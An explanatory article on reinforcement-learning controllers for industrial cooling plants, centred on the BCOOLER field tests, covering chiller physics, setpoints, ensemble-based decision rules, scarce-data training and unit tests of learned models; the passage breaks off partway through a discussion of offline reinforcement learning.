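# Running learned controllers on live industrial plants: scarce data, changing conditions, decision time, timescales and operating modes

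## What is a learned controller, and what does it control?

A learned controller is a computer program that uses a model or rule learned from data to choose the settings of physical equipment, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines run. Engineers have tried such programs on cooling plants, factory heating networks, chemical processes and fusion devices. Many use reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods for learning, from recorded or live trials, which actions earn the most reward over time. The best-documented industrial case is BCOOLER, which DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane tested in 2021 on two cooling plants, one serving a university campus and the other a commercial building with shops, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests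 and the difficulties that arose.

### The chiller plant

Both sites had a chiller plant, a common way to cool a large building. Sunlight, outside air, people, lights and computers add heat to the building. The load is the rate at which the cooling system must remove this heat, and engineers usually measure it in tons, where one ton is about 3.5 kilowatts. Fans blow the building's air across coils filled with cold water, which cools the air and warms the water. The plant then cools the water again.

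Water moves through the plant in two separate loops. The chilled water loop runs between the building and the chiller, a large refrigeration machine. Inside the chiller, a refrigerant absorbs heat from the chilled water as it evaporates at low pressure. A motor-driven compressor then squeezes the vapor, making it hotter, and the vapor condenses and releases its heat to the other loop, the condenser water. Pumps drive both loops. The loops exchange heat but not water (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022, *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*).

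The condenser water carries the building's heat, plus the heat from the compressor's electricity, to cooling towers outside. Fans in the towers move air past the water, and some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporation can only cool water down to the wet-bulb temperature, which is what a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth reads when air passes over it. On a humid day this limit is higher, so the towers can't cool the water as far.

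Much of the room for saving energy lies in the trade-off between the cooling towers and the chiller. A compressor needs less power when it pushes heat into colder water. Energy Design Resources' *Chiller Plant Efficiency*, a Californian design brief from around 2001, gives 85°F as the usual temperature of condenser water entering a chiller and says efficiency improves by about 1 to 2 percent for each degree below that. But colder condenser water requires faster tower fans, and fan power rises with the cube of the airflow, so doubling the airflow takes eight times the power. Guo and Barooah (2025) build this law into their plant simulator in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*.

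An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the tower fans draw 40 kW at full speed, and the chiller draws 500 kW when the fans run at 60 percent speed. Suppose also that raising the fans to 80 percent cools the condenser water by 3°F, that full speed cools it by another 2°F, and that the chiller uses 1.5 percent less power for each degree the water cools.

| Fan speed | Fan power (kW) | Chiller power (kW) | Total (kW) |
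|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.6 | 500.0 | 508.6 |
| 80% | 20.5 | 477.5 | 498.0 |
| 100% | 40.0 | 463.2 | 503.2 |

The total is lowest at 80 percent. On a real plant, the best point changes with the load, the outside temperature, the humidity, and the number of chillers and towers running. It can also be hard to find. Huang, Zuo and Sohn (2017) point out in *Improved Cooling Tower Control of Legacy Chiller Plants* that once the fans are at full speed, asking for even colder water changes nothing. A search program that starts among these settings finds no difference between neighboring ones and may stop there, far from the optimum.

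### Setpoints, and who chooses them

An operator or a program chooses a setpoint, a target value such as 44°F for the water leaving a chiller. A local device, typically a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, then adjusts a motor, valve or fan from second to second to reach it. The controller bases each adjustment on the current error (the difference between the sensor reading and the setpoint), the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing.

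Supervisory control sits above this local regulation and chooses the setpoints and which machines are on. Most plants use a rule-based controller for this, hand-written logic that cooling engineers call the "sequence of operations". It runs in the building management system, the computer system that operates the building's equipment. The rules can be very simple. At the plant in Washington, D.C., that Huang and colleagues studied, the local controller held the water leaving the towers at a constant 85°F.

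Fixed rules are generally robust, and operators know how they behave. However, Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, argued that engineers cannot write a rule for every operating scenario, that the machines in a cooling system affect one another in nonlinear ways, and that sites differ enough that a model tuned for one may not suit another. Luo and colleagues add that the plant changes as equipment ages and loads shift, so rules that were well tuned at first may not stay that way.

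A learned controller normally replaces only the supervisory layer. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The factory's high-temperature heating network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity, along with a gas boiler and storage tanks. An RL program replaces the supervisory rules, while the factory's existing logic controller still sequences the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of one tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85°C during production), the old rules take over again. A return to the rule-based controller, whether automatic or at an operator's command, is called a fallback.

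This layering makes the learning problem smaller, because the program has to learn which water temperature to request but can leave the compressor speed to the chiller. It also hides part of the plant from the learned controller, whose requests pass through local control logic. Lademann and colleagues note that manufacturers often do not disclose that logic, and at BCOOLER's sites the building management system could alter a requested action before passing it on.

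### The plant as a reinforcement learning problem

RL researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. At each time step the controller observes a state and takes an action, and the plant moves to a new state and yields a reward.

In BCOOLER, a step lasted five minutes, and the state was a list of 50 sensor readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on, chosen from 176 available. In theory the state should contain everything that affects what happens next, but practitioners also use the word for sensor readings that leave some of it out. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the example of buildup inside pipes, which affects how a plant runs but isn't measured by any instrument.

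Each action consisted of 12 choices. At one of the two sites, these included a water temperature between 40 and 52°F for each of three chillers, the temperature and flow of the condenser water, and the number of towers and pumps to run. Two kinds of limits apply. Action constraints restrict the settings themselves, such as "no chiller setpoint above 42°F", so a program can check them before acting. Observation constraints restrict later sensor readings, such as "the supply water must stay below 45°F", so a program can only predict whether a given action will respect them.

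The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used during the step, so using less energy earned a higher reward. The more complex reward at Darmstadt combines the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for wrong temperatures and for switching machines on. Someone has to decide how heavily to penalize a tank for being too cold, relative to the money saved by using electricity when it is cheap.

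A policy is the rule that maps the current readings to an action. The sequence of operations is a policy too, one that people wrote by hand. RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ makes distant rewards count for less. The horizon is how far ahead the sum runs.

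A program cannot compute the return in advance, so it learns to estimate it. A value function Q(s, a) estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s and then continuing with a given policy. With a good estimate, the program can improve the policy by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state. It then re-estimates Q from the data the new policy produces and repeats the process. RL researchers call this policy iteration.

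The horizon matters because an action's drawbacks and benefits can arrive at different times. When a controller lowers the condenser water temperature, the fans draw more power at once, but the chiller benefits only after the colder water reaches it. Too short a horizon would include more of the extra fan energy than of the chiller's savings. BCOOLER's value function covered energy use over the next 15 minutes, or three steps, with no discounting. Luo and colleagues chose a fixed window partly because facility managers find it easier to understand than a discount factor. The Darmstadt network needs a far longer horizon because its tanks allow the factory to make heat when electricity prices are favorable and use it later. Lademann and colleagues therefore argue that the objective should span at least the daily price cycle.

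The last basic idea is exploration, which means deliberately trying actions whose effects are uncertain to learn from them. A bad trial does no harm in a simulated game, but on a plant it can leave a building hot. Guo and Barooah say researchers typically develop RL controllers on simulators first because such experiments are risky and costly.

### The alternative with an explicit model

Control engineers already had a method for looking ahead, called model predictive control (MPC). It uses an explicit model of the plant, often built from physics equations. At each step, a program takes the current readings and forecasts of load and weather, uses the model to predict the effects of candidate settings over a coming period, and applies the cheapest settings that stay within the limits. It repeats this at the next step with fresh readings.

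The Washington study is a compact example with a single decision, the condenser water setpoint. Huang and colleagues' program searches for the setpoint that minimizes the predicted energy of chillers and towers together over the period:

minimize ∫ (P_chiller + P_tower) dt, with T_low ≤ T_setpoint ≤ T_high

The lower limit is set by the forecast wet-bulb temperature, because the towers cannot cool water below it. The plant's old control system could not easily run the optimization, so in this design operators enter each new setpoint by hand. In simulations using the plant's past loads and weather, the method saved up to about 9.67 percent of the yearly energy used by the chillers and towers.

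BCOOLER's RL uses no equations for the plant. Its value function, learned from operating data, directly estimates how well each action will perform. Luo and colleagues chose RL partly because MPC needs a detailed physical model that someone must develop, validate and maintain for every building. But RL depends heavily on data. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, list RL's weaknesses as the amount of experience it needs, safety during exploration, and policies that are hard to interpret. They credit MPC with handling constraints naturally, but cite work in which plain rules beat it once uncertainty in the model exceeded roughly 67 percent.

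Reinforcement learning (RL) and model-predictive control (MPC) overlap in practice. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes its controller as an RL agent in the abstract. The controller used a model learned from data, and within a few hours it could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor at Google. Where the model comes from and who has to keep it up to date probably matter more to a plant's owner than whether the controller is called RL or MPC.

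### From Google's data centers to a list of obstacles

Google began applying machine learning to its data centers around 2014. Evans and Gao's 2016 system used ensembles of neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. An ensemble is several networks trained on the same task, and their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. One ensemble predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy used by its computers. Two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommended actions would not break operating limits. Google reported a 40 percent reduction in cooling energy, but Jadhav and Liu note that this figure later drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

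At that stage the system only recommended actions, which operators vetted and carried out. They told the developers that this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes the program received a snapshot of the plant, discarded low-confidence actions, and sent its choice to the data center, where the local system checked the instructions again. Operators could switch back to the rules at any time. BCOOLER used the core of this method in commercial buildings. These were harder to control because their load depends on the people inside, while a data center's load stays fairly steady. BCOOLER also had to manage several chillers and meet many more constraints.

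A 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues names nine challenges that explain why RL succeeds in simulation and struggles elsewhere. A controller may have to learn from fixed logs of an earlier controller, and from few live samples. It faces many sensors and many possible actions, safety limits, systems that it can observe only in part, and goals that are vague or in conflict. Operators want explanations, the controller must make decisions in real time, and the effects of its actions may arrive after long or unknown delays. The challenges apply to robots and recommender systems as well as cooling plants.

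A 2020 follow-up by Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, turned every challenge except explanation into a measurable test on simulated tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. Two leading algorithms failed quickly when several of the challenges appeared together, even in mild form. These results come from simulated bodies and 2020 algorithms, but the failures resemble what engineers have met on plants.

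Luo and colleagues recognized several of their own difficulties in the 2019 list and described operating modes and multiple timescales as less familiar. Six obstacles recur on live plants. Data are scarce, because a plant measured every five minutes yields only about 300 records a day. Conditions shift as scale builds up in heat exchangers, sensors drift and the weather changes. Decision time is short. BCOOLER had about a minute to choose among a very large number of possible combinations of settings. Actions take effect on several timescales, from a water flow that responds within five minutes to a chiller rotation that must balance out over weeks. A plant may have several operating modes, such as "free cooling" in cold weather, when the compressors are idle and different settings and limits apply. Constraints are hard to write down, because a facility manager who can spot a violation at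 a glance may never have had to write every limit as a formula in advance.

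## How does a learned controller choose its next settings?

Every five minutes, BCOOLER pairs the 50 current sensor readings with a large number of candidate settings. For each candidate, neural networks predict how much energy the plant would use and whether any reading would cross a limit. The program discards the candidates that look likely to break a limit and picks one of the rest. Once a day, it retrains the networks on all the data the plant has recorded so far.

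### What the networks predict

Luo and colleagues write the task as maximizing the expected return under two conditions:

x ≤ aₜ ≤ y at every step, and c(later readings) ≤ u

Here x and y are the bounds on the settings, c is a function of later readings (such as the highest water temperature over a period), and u is the limit on c. The period for c can differ from the period over which the program counts energy, since an action may affect temperature and energy use at different speeds. In the 2021 tests, both periods were 15 minutes.

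A common way to handle the second condition is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reading crosses its limit. The team found it very hard to set these penalties, because small violations were tolerable but nobody could easily say how much they should reduce the reward. They chose to predict energy and the readings that have limits separately, so BCOOLER respects the limits if its predictions are right.

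Each network takes in 62 numbers, the 50 readings and the 12 values of a candidate action, and predicts energy use and 24 readings that have limits. The networks are small, with 128 units in each hidden layer. Each group of predictions has its own branch, so that it can use only the inputs relevant to it. BCOOLER has ten of these networks, which share the same design but start from different random weights and receive the training data in different orders.

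### What the networks learn from

Each training example consists of the readings at one moment in the plant's records, the settings that the controller chose then, and what happened over the next 15 minutes. The target for energy is the average power over those 15 minutes. The target for a reading is its maximum over the same period if it has an upper limit, and its minimum if it has a lower limit.

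In an invented example, the plant draws 480, 500 and 520 kW in the three steps after an action, while the supply water measures 43.8, 44.6 and 44.1°F. The energy target is the average, 500 kW. The temperature target is the maximum, 44.6°F, because a limit applies to the peak, which the average of about 44.2°F would hide. Training then rescales each target by its own average and spread, so that errors in kilowatts don't outweigh errors in degrees, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the squared errors.

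RL researchers call this kind of target, which adds up or summarizes what happened, a Monte Carlo target. The 15-minute window contains two further decisions, made by whatever controller was running the plant at the time. So the networks estimate what follows if a given action is taken now and that earlier controller then carries on, not what the best possible controller would achieve.

That was a deliberate choice, reflected in the name BCOOLER, which stands for "BVE-based COnstrained Optimization Learner with Ensemble Regularization". BVE is behavior value estimation, a method that Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*. Their program learns the value of the policy that produced the data and improves on it only once, at deployment, by choosing the action with the highest estimated value. They tested it on recorded video-game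 play, where it could gather no new data. BCOOLER repeats the cycle every day on a real plant. Each day's policy is a one-step improvement on the earlier ones, and the plant's response becomes training data for the next policy.

### Why not temporal-difference learning?

Most RL programs that learn a value function use a different target. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the target for an action is the reward from one step plus the network's own estimate of everything after it:

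rₜ + γQ(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))

Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says its advantage is that a program can compute the target without waiting for a whole sequence to finish. This hardly matters for BCOOLER, which waits only 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues give four reasons for not using TD, some stronger than others.

One claim is that the fixed window, chosen partly for the facility managers' sake, needn't reduce performance. The cited evidence is *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018), which compared otherwise matched programs trained with fixed-window Monte Carlo targets and with TD targets. The main task was to collect health kits in a three-dimensional maze. The Monte Carlo targets did about as well as TD even when the reward was delayed by up to 32 steps or the number of kits was cut from 16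 to 2. This gives only limited support for using a fixed window in a cooling plant, because the study deliberately left out tasks like cooling control, which have continuous actions and short lists of readings as input. Its programs also trained for 60 million steps. At one step every five minutes, a plant would need about 570 years to collect that many.

The argument from maximums is more specific to the plant. A sum of rewards splits into the first reward plus the sum of the rest, which is what makes the TD formula work. A maximum also splits, into the larger of the first reading and the maximum of the rest, and *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) develops learning rules on that basis. TD for maximums is therefore possible, but it can give wrong predictions when the next reading is uncertain. Suppose the water is at 45°F now and is equally likely to be at 44 or 46°F next. The maximum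 will be 45 or 46°F, so it averages 45.5°F. A program that bootstraps from the average next temperature compares the current 45°F with that average, also 45°F, and predicts 45°F, which is too low. The paper notes that an early method for maximum rewards made this kind of mistake by swapping the average and the maximum.

TD's great advantage is that it can estimate the value of one policy from data that another policy produced, but this is risky when the program learns only from old data. To compute a training target, the program typically takes the highest estimated value among the possible next actions, including some that the plant has never tried. A neural network can badly overrate an action it has no data on. Taking the maximum tends to select these overestimates, and the training target passes them back to earlier states. In live training, the program would soon try the overrated action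 and correct its estimate. It can't do that with a fixed record, and Gulcehre and colleagues show that the estimates may grow without bound. Monte Carlo targets avoid this problem during training because they are calculated only from what actually happened.

The remaining reason is the amount of computation. BCOOLER chooses its settings by searching up to 100,000 candidates, and a TD target would require running that search for the next state of every training example. A month of records holds about 10,000 examples, so one pass through them would take up to about a billion evaluations of each network.

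TD is still the usual choice in offline RL, which learns from a fixed record without live trials. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), its errors often accumulate because estimates are built on other estimates, and a common remedy is to use several steps of real rewards before bootstrapping. However, this makes it unclear which policy the value function describes. BCOOLER's targets have the same ambiguity because its records combine many days of slightly different policies. The effect is probably small, since each window includes only two later decisions.

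*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025), a more recent industrial design, also trains on observed results. It controls the start-up of a polymer reactor and changes of paper grade on a paper machine. These operations have a natural end, so the program can add up the rewards to the end of each recorded run and fit a network to the totals. In simulation, HOFLON beat a leading offline RL method and on average also beat the best run in its training records. The comparison with the offline RL method doesn't isolate the effect of training on these totals, because the two programs also choose their actions differently.

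### What ten networks can disagree about

For each candidate, BCOOLER computes the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of the ten predictions. σ should be small when the records contain many similar cases, because the networks' predictions should then be close together. If there are few similar cases, the networks have to extrapolate, and their different starting weights lead to different predictions.

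Luo and colleagues take this technique from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) but use only part of it. The original method also trained each network to predict how noisy the data are. *CLEAR* (2025) makes this point in criticizing the loose use of the term "deep ensemble". BCOOLER's networks predict single values, so σ measures only how much the networks disagree.

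The difference matters for a safety margin. Suppose the limit is 45°F, and the same settings lead to a peak of 44.0°F on half of afternoons and 45.6°F on the other half, depending on how many people come into the building. Ten well-trained networks could all predict 44.8°F, with almost no spread, so the settings would pass the check but break the limit half the time. More data would, if anything, make this worse, because the networks would agree more closely while the number of visitors stayed just as unpredictable.

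The networks in an ensemble can also agree on an inaccurate prediction. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that when members' solutions are highly correlated, their uncertainty estimates are narrow even if the prediction is wrong. The mean plus one standard deviation is a sensible margin, but it therefore doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold 84 percent of the time, as it would with a well-calibrated bell curve.

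### The decision rule

The program first generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the action constraints. (Hand-written rules choose the number of chillers separately, because that decision has effects well beyond 15 minutes.) It then predicts the outcome of each combination and keeps a candidate a only if, for every reading with an upper limit u,

μ_c(a) + ασ_c(a) ≤ u

BCOOLER sets the constant α to 1, so the margin is one standard deviation. For a lower limit, the margin presumably has the opposite sign.

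In 95 percent of steps the program exploits what it knows. It takes the remaining candidate with the highest value of

−μ_E(a) − ασ_E(a)

where E is the predicted energy use. This is the same as taking the lowest predicted energy after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5 percent, about 14 steps a day, it explores. Uncertainty now counts in a candidate's favor:

score(a) = −μ_E(a) + ασ_E(a)

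The program then draws a candidate at random, with probabilities that rise with the score:

P(aᵢ) = exp(β·scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·scoreⱼ)

Luo and colleagues set β to 0.01 and call it the exploration temperature, though in this formula a higher β makes the draw less random.

An illustration with three invented candidates and a limit of 45°F on the supply water shows the rule at work.

| Candidate | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Temperature plus margin (°F) | Power plus penalty (kW) | Power minus bonus (kW) |
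|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 44.5 | 510 | 490 |
| B | 470 ± 60 | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 44.5 | 530 | 410 |
| C | 450 ± 5 | 44.8 ± 0.6 | 45.4 | dropped | dropped |

C has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is under the limit, but the networks' temperature predictions vary so much that adding the margin puts C over the limit and rules it out. When the program exploits, it chooses A, because the extra uncertainty about B outweighs B's 30 kW advantage. When it explores, B's score is 80 kW better than A's, which makes B e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely, so the program picks B about 69 percent of the time and A about 31 percent.

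If the plant tries B and power is around 440 kW, later training should lower the ten predictions and bring them closer together. After enough such trials, the estimate for B might be 445 ± 15 kW, and the program would then choose B when exploiting. If B performs badly, the estimate rises, and the plant will have run poorly for a few five-minute steps.

Besides discouraging unfamiliar settings, the penalty guards against prediction errors. Among 100,000 predictions, some will be too low by chance, and a program that always picks the lowest will tend to pick those. Errors are likely to be largest where the networks disagree most, so BCOOLER's penalty moves those candidates down the list. Gamble and Gao's data center system was stricter and removed low-confidence actions altogether.

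When thousands of candidates remain, the exploration rule is less selective than the example suggests. If one candidate scored 100 kW better than each of 9,999 equal others, the program would draw it less than 0.03 percent of the time. Exploration is then close to a uniform random draw from the actions that seem safe, slightly favoring the promising ones. This assumes the scores are in kilowatts, which the BCOOLER paper doesn't confirm. If they were in the rescaled units used in training, where most differences are a few points at most, the draw would be even closer to uniform.

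Luo and colleagues found earlier work that used ensemble disagreement as a bonus and other work that used it as a penalty, but none that combined the two in this way. They never ran BCOOLER without the penalty or without exploration, because a fair comparison would have needed more time on the plant than they had. They justify each part of the rule by reasoning and by results from other tasks.

### Why search instead of training a policy network?

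Many RL programs avoid the search. In an actor-critic method, one network (the critic) estimates values and a second (the actor) learns to output a good action directly. Once trained, the actor needs only one quick calculation per decision, which would be an advantage on a five-minute schedule.

Luo and colleagues decided against an actor mainly because of the constraints. BCOOLER had to stay within 59 limits on its settings and 24 on later readings, and some of these limits interacted. They thought it would be difficult to build a network whose outputs satisfied them all, and that it would require careful tuning of each limit's weight in the reward. A search program can instead check each candidate against the limits.

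An actor usually improves by small steps in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate, so it can settle on an action that is better than similar actions but worse than a very different one. Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025) argue in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* that limits on the actions make this problem worse by breaking up the space of options. Their method, which has no actor, did better than actor-critic programs on simulated tasks with restricted actions but only about as well on the ordinary versions, so its advantage seems to depend on the restrictions.

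Durkin and colleagues add a reason that applies to learning from records. An actor can drift toward actions that the critic overrates, and nothing in the data corrects it. HOFLON therefore also optimizes at run time, choosing the action that maximizes

Q(s, a) − λ₁φ(s, a) − λ₂‖a − a_previous‖²

The term φ comes from a separate network trained to reproduce the state-action pairs in the records. The network reproduces unfamiliar pairs poorly, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar action. BCOOLER uses ensemble disagreement for the same purpose. The last term discourages sudden changes, and engineers can adjust λ₁ and λ₂ without retraining.

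The opposite approach is to put the limits into the reward and train a policy network to respect them. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) does this for chiller scheduling at an Australian university. It ranks the constraints and, at each step, penalizes the controller only for the most important one that the controller has broken. The controller can earn a positive reward only when it has met all the hard constraints. Ranking avoids having to weigh every limit against every other, which was the tuning problem that worried the BCOOLER team.

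The same idea has been tested in video compression. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts BCOOLER with MuZero-RC, a DeepMind program that decides how finely to encode each video frame within a data budget. After each video, the program receives a reward of +1 if it beat its own past record and −1 if it didn't, with budget overruns compared first and picture quality second. It exceeded the budget on about 20 percent of test videos, against 64 percent for the standard encoder, so even a well-trained policy can break a limit that it learned only through rewards.

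Keeping the limits outside the reward also makes them easier to change. BCOOLER's networks predict the peak temperature, and the program then compares it with the limit. If a facility manager lowers the limit from 45 to 44°F, the program can apply the new value at the next step. A policy network trained with the old limit in its reward would generally need retraining, unless the limit was one of its inputs.

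The number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of settings that BCOOLER has to prune its search to decide in time. Korkmaz and colleagues note that sampling becomes less efficient as actions gain more dimensions, so choosing settings could be much harder for a plant with 50 of them than for one with 12. BCOOLER also searches only for the next action, whereas model predictive control can plan a sequence of actions. If a setting helps only when a particular change follows it ten minutes later, and the plant's earlier controllers never made that change, the networks have no data from which to learn the benefit.

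## How can it learn from a plant's own scarce records?

BCOOLER recorded data in five-minute steps, so a full day gave 288 records, only about 14 of which came from exploration. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plants, and the facility managers expected BCOOLER to match the existing rules within a few weeks. In three weeks of continuous control, it would have to learn the effects of 12 settings from about 6,000 records, 300 of them exploratory. During the test it ran the plant only on alternate days, which halves those numbers.

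Researchers usually develop offline RL on benchmark datasets with around a million samples for one simple simulated task. A plant that logs a sample every five minutes would need nine and a half years to collect that many. Consecutive samples would also be nearly the same, because the load and water temperatures change little in five minutes.

The rule-based controllers had left almost ten times as many records as BCOOLER produced, but those records turned out to be a poor source of data.

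### Why the old controller's records are uninformative

A rule-based controller always responds to the same conditions with the same settings. Suppose it starts a second pump exactly when the load exceeds 500 tons, and the plant draws 30 kW more above that load than the trend below it would suggest. A model that attributes the extra 30 kW to the pump fits every record as well as one that attributes it all to the high load. Their predictions differ only for operation the plant has never tried, such as running one pump at 600 tons, where the first model predicts a 30 kW saving and the second predicts none.

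Ten more years of the same operation wouldn't separate the pump's effect on power from the load's. An engineer who saw power jump at exactly 500 tons would suspect the pump, but a neural network lacks that background knowledge, and real rules may change several settings at the same load. A few trials with one pump at high load would separate the two effects. If other influences move the plant's power by about 20 kW from one record to the next, 16 records with one pump running at 600 tons would estimate the pump's effect with a typical error of 5 kW (20/√16).

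Many settings hardly changed in BCOOLER's older records, so the team's early networks learned to predict energy use from the sensor readings alone. Their prediction error was low because the settings added almost no information in those records. But BCOOLER works by comparing predictions for up to 100,000 combinations of settings, and a network that doesn't use the settings predicts the same energy use for every combination.

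In their 2018 study of model predictive control at Google, Lazic, Lu and colleagues measured how much the source of the data matters on a live server floor. They fitted the same kind of linear model to three sets of data and let each model run the floor for about a day:

- three hours in which a program moved the fans and water valves at random, in small steps within a safe range;
- a week of records from the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data;
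- three hours in which a program always applied the settings that looked best under its current model.

When temperature and pressure were close to target, fan power and water cost 110 units with the model trained on random exploration, 118 with the model trained on a week of PID records, and 140 with the program that always took the action it currently rated best. The order was the same in all four combinations of water temperature and server load. One day per model is a short test, but there is a convincing explanation for why the PID records were less useful than random exploration. The PID controllers held the air leaving each cooling unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the water entering it, so a model could learn that offset and miss the effect of the fans and valves. The poor result for the program without random trials also supports BCOOLER's choice to keep exploring,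 since a learned controller that always takes the action it rates best leaves uninformative records too.

### Testing what a network has learned about each setting

Average prediction error couldn't reveal the problem, so Luo and colleagues wrote what they call unit tests, borrowing the software term for a check on one small part of a program. They first worked out how energy use and other readings should respond to a setting, using cooling experts' advice and the plant's history. To find the effect of running a second chiller, for example, they took only records with an outdoor wet-bulb temperature between 55 and 60°F and plotted chiller power against load. Two chillers used more power than one at around 200 tons but less at 800 tons.

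Then they took a single record, changed one setting while holding everything else fixed, and compared the network's response with the expected one. In one test the chillers had a setpoint of 42°F, and the network had to predict how energy use would change if the setpoint moved up or down by half a degree. The team eventually had a few dozen such relationships and generated so many tests from them that nobody could inspect each result, so they combined them into one score:

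score = mean over r of [ mean over d of |pred(d, r) − actual(d, r)| / norm(r) ]

Here r is a relationship, d is a record, pred is the change the network predicts and actual is the change the team expects. The divisor norm(r) puts kilowatts, degrees and flow rates on a common scale. It is usually the standard deviation of the expected trend, but for energy the team chose a constant by hand because most of the variation in energy use came from the weather.

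The table applies the formula to three invented tests with one record each. The number in brackets is the error divided by the scale.

| Change to one setting | Expected effect | Scale | Network that makes no use of settings | Network that responds to settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller setpoint up 0.5°F | −5 kW | 10 kW | 0 kW (0.5) | −4 kW (0.1) |
| Second condenser pump off | −30 kW | 10 kW | 0 kW (3.0) | −22 kW (0.8) |
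| Flow setpoint up 100 gallons a minute | +100 | 50 | 0 (2.0) | +90 (0.2) |
| Score | | | 1.83 | 0.37 |

This score became the main factor in deciding whether to put a new model on the plant. But the tests cover only effects that someone thought to expect, and they change one setting at a time, so a network could pass them all and still be wrong about a combination. The expected values also came partly from the same old records. Those records are useful for the number of chillers, which had varied at similar loads. For a setting that the rules never varied, the team presumably had little except the experts' judgment to rely on.

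### Making the network use the settings

Once the team could detect the fault, the fix that helped most at first was giving the networks fewer inputs. For each prediction, they began with the few settings that directly affect it, then added a handful of sensor readings that scored high on a measure of importance. They left out known strong confounders, which are readings that vary together with a setting, so a network can attribute the setting's effect to them. This reduced the 176 available readings to 50. More elaborate inputs, such as nonlinear combinations of readings, brought no major improvement.

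Fewer inputs probably help because the network can infer the settings from many of the readings. Under fixed rules, a pump that is running now will almost certainly be running in five minutes, so a network that receives the current flow reading can predict energy use without the requested flow. Without that reading, the requested flow becomes the best available predictor. Removing inputs sometimes raised the average prediction error, which the team accepted in exchange for a network that had learned what the settings do.

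Different predictions also need different inputs. Predicting water flow may require only the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, while predicting energy requires almost every setting. The team therefore gave each group of predictions its own branch and chose the inputs for each branch separately. On the unit tests, the branched networks matched the expected effects much better than a standard network that used the same inputs for every prediction.

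Even then, the networks could not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, a serious gap because those pumps draw a lot of power. One solution was to throw away the larger dataset and train only on the records BCOOLER had produced.

Luo and colleagues hypothesize that the old records did harm, even though the informative ones were still there, because strong correlations in the old data kept the network from separating out the pumps' effect. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this is plausible. Suppose a network that wrongly ignores the pump's power use is off by 30 kW whenever the pump departs from the old rule, which happens in a fifth of BCOOLER's records. With BCOOLER's records alone, the mistake adds 30² / 5 = 180 to the average squared error. With ten old records for every new one, it adds only about 16. If unavoidable noise already contributes 400,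 correcting the mistake reduces the total error substantially in the first case and hardly at all in the second, so training may not correct it once the old records are added.

Discarding the old records has drawbacks. They covered more of the year than BCOOLER's own three months of mild weather, and a new controller has no data of its own on its first day. Keeping both sets but giving the new records more weight might have preserved some of the benefits of each. As with the decision rule, the team had no time to test how much each remedy contributed to the savings.

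### Learning without any live trials

BCOOLER could tolerate some bad five-minute steps, but the operators of a commercial data center often can't. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a controller for two server rooms in China that host a large video-sharing website. They trained it entirely on old records.

Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which blow air across coils of chilled water and into the cold aisles in front of the servers. The controller sets each unit's fan speed and water valve, so a room with 11 units has 22 settings. The team had about 180,000 records from 20 months in Room A and 140,000 from 15 months in Room B, all at five-minute intervals. That is far more data than BCOOLER had, but it varied just as little. PID controllers had run the units as a group, and the operators rarely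 changed the temperature setpoints, so the fan speeds and valve openings stayed within narrow ranges.

Zhan and colleagues use temporal-difference learning, with its tendency to overrate actions missing from the records, and narrow records leave a great many actions missing. Most offline RL methods respond with pessimism. In a common version, the program maximizes

Q(s, π(s)) − D(π, π_old)

where D measures how far the new policy π departs from the policy that produced the records. If the records are narrow, a strong penalty of this kind holds the program close to the very controller it is supposed to improve on.

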